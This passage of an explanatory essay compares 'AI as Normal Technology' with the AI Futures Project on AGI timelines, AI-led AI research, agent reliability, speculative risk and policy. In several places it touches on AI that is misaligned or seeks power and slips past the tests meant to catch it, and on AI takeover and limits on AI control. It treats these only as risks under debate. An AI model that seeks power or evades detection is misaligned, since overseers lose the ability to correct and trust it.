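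They don't expect to fail it. They think that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as its design. They also think nobody will build strong AGI in a lab by making language models bigger, because such a system would have to learn from real use. They think their framework might remain useful until strong AGI arrives, if it arrives slowly in this way, but they don't claim to foresee what would follow.

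Both groups also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned for now, because researchers have not solved alignment and tests often fail to detect misaligned behavior. No system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Current systems should not have autonomous control of data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

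This is almost exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend at the first arrow in their diagram, and three leading proponents of the risk have signed it. The proponents still expect such limits to fail against superhuman AI. They also think handing important decisions to AI may eventually make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe.

Narayanan is more opposed to handing over control than they are. In his keynote, he said a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the systems were aligned. In this respect he is closer to Kulveit and colleagues, who also think aligned AI could leave people without influence.

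### Evidence on AI doing AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, but such a large rise in six months is hard to dismiss.

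In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that Claude could do its 26 percent of the work instantly, and that everything else took as long as before. Research would then go faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. If it did 90 percent instantly, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. The formula is crude, because it treats research as a fixed list of tasks and ignores Claude's help with the rest. But it explains why automation could have little effect for a long time and a very large one near the end. The AI Futures Project can argue that modest effects in 2026 are no reason to expect modest effects later. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the last 10 percent is probably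 the hardest to automate.

In his keynote, Narayanan described a test his group designed to examine those harder parts. The team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have written a paper about but not yet made public. The agents can't look up the answer, and the researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, can evaluate what the agents produce. The problems are somewhat open-ended, so the agents have to use judgment.

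Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported the first two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their essay about the study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

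The results fit Narayanan's explanation that AI is much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs. No simple test shows whether a research question was worth asking. But two cases are very few, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may be hard to convince of another. Newer models have come out since. Anthropic's index and this study measure different things, and both could be right if Claude leads many well-defined projects while people still decide which projects matter.

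Narayanan's team has also measured how reliable agents are. A score of 70 percent could mean that an agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, or that it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time at every task. The first kind of agent is useful if people give it only the tasks it can do, while the second is hard to leave unsupervised on any task. In the team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An AI company that wants research to run without people would need agents that are both accurate and reliable.

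### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and the 2 percent reflected imprecise measurements, so more observations settled the matter. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, further study is unlikely to settle the question, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

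"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could find out. By this definition, a particular asteroid's possible collision with Earth was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. The paper also classes catastrophic misalignment as speculative, because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that research might confirm or refute.

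The AI Futures Project argues that the distinction fails. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would give nuclear war, like the asteroid, a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. Everyone else has to estimate it, and the estimates differ widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter at 40 percent or more. The AI Futures Project also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust by AI seriously, although nobody has a precise model of that risk either.

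The first objection is too strong. Astronomers could determine the asteroid's course by observing it, but no observation in 2025 could reveal what a president will decide in 2034. That difference is useful even if someone who knew the future would not need it. But catastrophic misalignment is only partly like the asteroid. Researchers might find out whether a certain kind of training produces systems that seek power, but they could not find out whether companies will use that training or whether governments will stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves insist that AI's future depends on human choices, which makes the risk more like nuclear war than their label suggests.

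A "speculative" risk can still be large, and waiting for more evidence can be unsafe. Astronomers worked out the asteroid's course about seven years before it could have hit, but AI researchers may not learn whether misalignment is dangerous before someone builds a dangerous system.

The AI Futures Project compares the essay's attitude to the early debate about COVID-19. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" saw how quickly the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" accepted the growth figures but thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, because most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. Cowen was not sure who was right but leaned towards the growthers. The AI Futures Project thinks people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof.

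The comparison is good evidence that an unproven risk can be real and urgent, but weaker evidence about AI, because in March 2020 people knew that pandemics happen and could count the cases. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and researchers can't yet measure how close one is. The AI Futures Project anticipates the complaint that it picked a convenient example, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. It replies that it only wants people to weigh uncertain risks with the best tools they have, and not to treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety.

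### Deciding what to do before the risk is known

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to speculative risks by treating the reduction of uncertainty as a major goal, for instance by funding research and requiring companies to report problems. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls the pair "maybe 75% allies". The two groups disagree strongly about how likely a catastrophe is, but much less about what to do first.

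An example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a policy would reduce its probability by a tenth. The policy is worth its price if:

probability of disaster × 0.1 × $1 trillion > cost of the policy

If the policy costs $100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. If it costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 10 percent. People who put the risk at 1 percent and at 20 percent should both support the cheap policy, but they will disagree about the expensive one. Human extinction would be far worse than a $1 trillion loss, so someone who includes it could find much more expensive policies worthwhile at low probabilities.

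Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They say forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from, so their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Nobody knows how much a policy would reduce the risk either, and some policies might increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe nonproliferation would. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

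These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but a government still has to decide whether to restrict AI. If it declines because the probability is unknown, it accepts whatever the risk turns out to be. The argument about freedom is also weaker against limits on a few very large companies than against limits on ordinary users. The AI Futures Project says that it wants limits on those companies, along with treaties between countries, and that it does not favor banning open-source AI while leaving the companies alone.

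*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that accompanies a July 2026 proposal for an international agreement to slow down the development of superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is for changes that might otherwise happen in a single year to take perhaps a decade. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The agreement is meant to give society some of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor think it will have anyway. If they are right about the pace, the agreement would have considerable drawbacks and little benefit, but if they are wrong, their own plan of gradual adaptation might need something like it.

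The AI Futures Project adds that a distant danger can still justify action now. People wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and big-city housing, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. Even if transformative AI is 50 years away, it would affect people alive today. Preparations made this early may turn out to be useless, as Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy with the Industrial Revolution suggests, but that is a better reason to keep them cheap than to postpone them all.

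Governments that are ready to change course, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, also need to know when to do it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system, which would report when agents became capable enough to transform particular fields. The two groups are also working together on measurements that could show which of them is right. But neither the essay nor the joint statement specifies a result that should make a government act. In the example of the two growth curves, a government that waited until it could clearly tell them apart would have had about a year left to respond.
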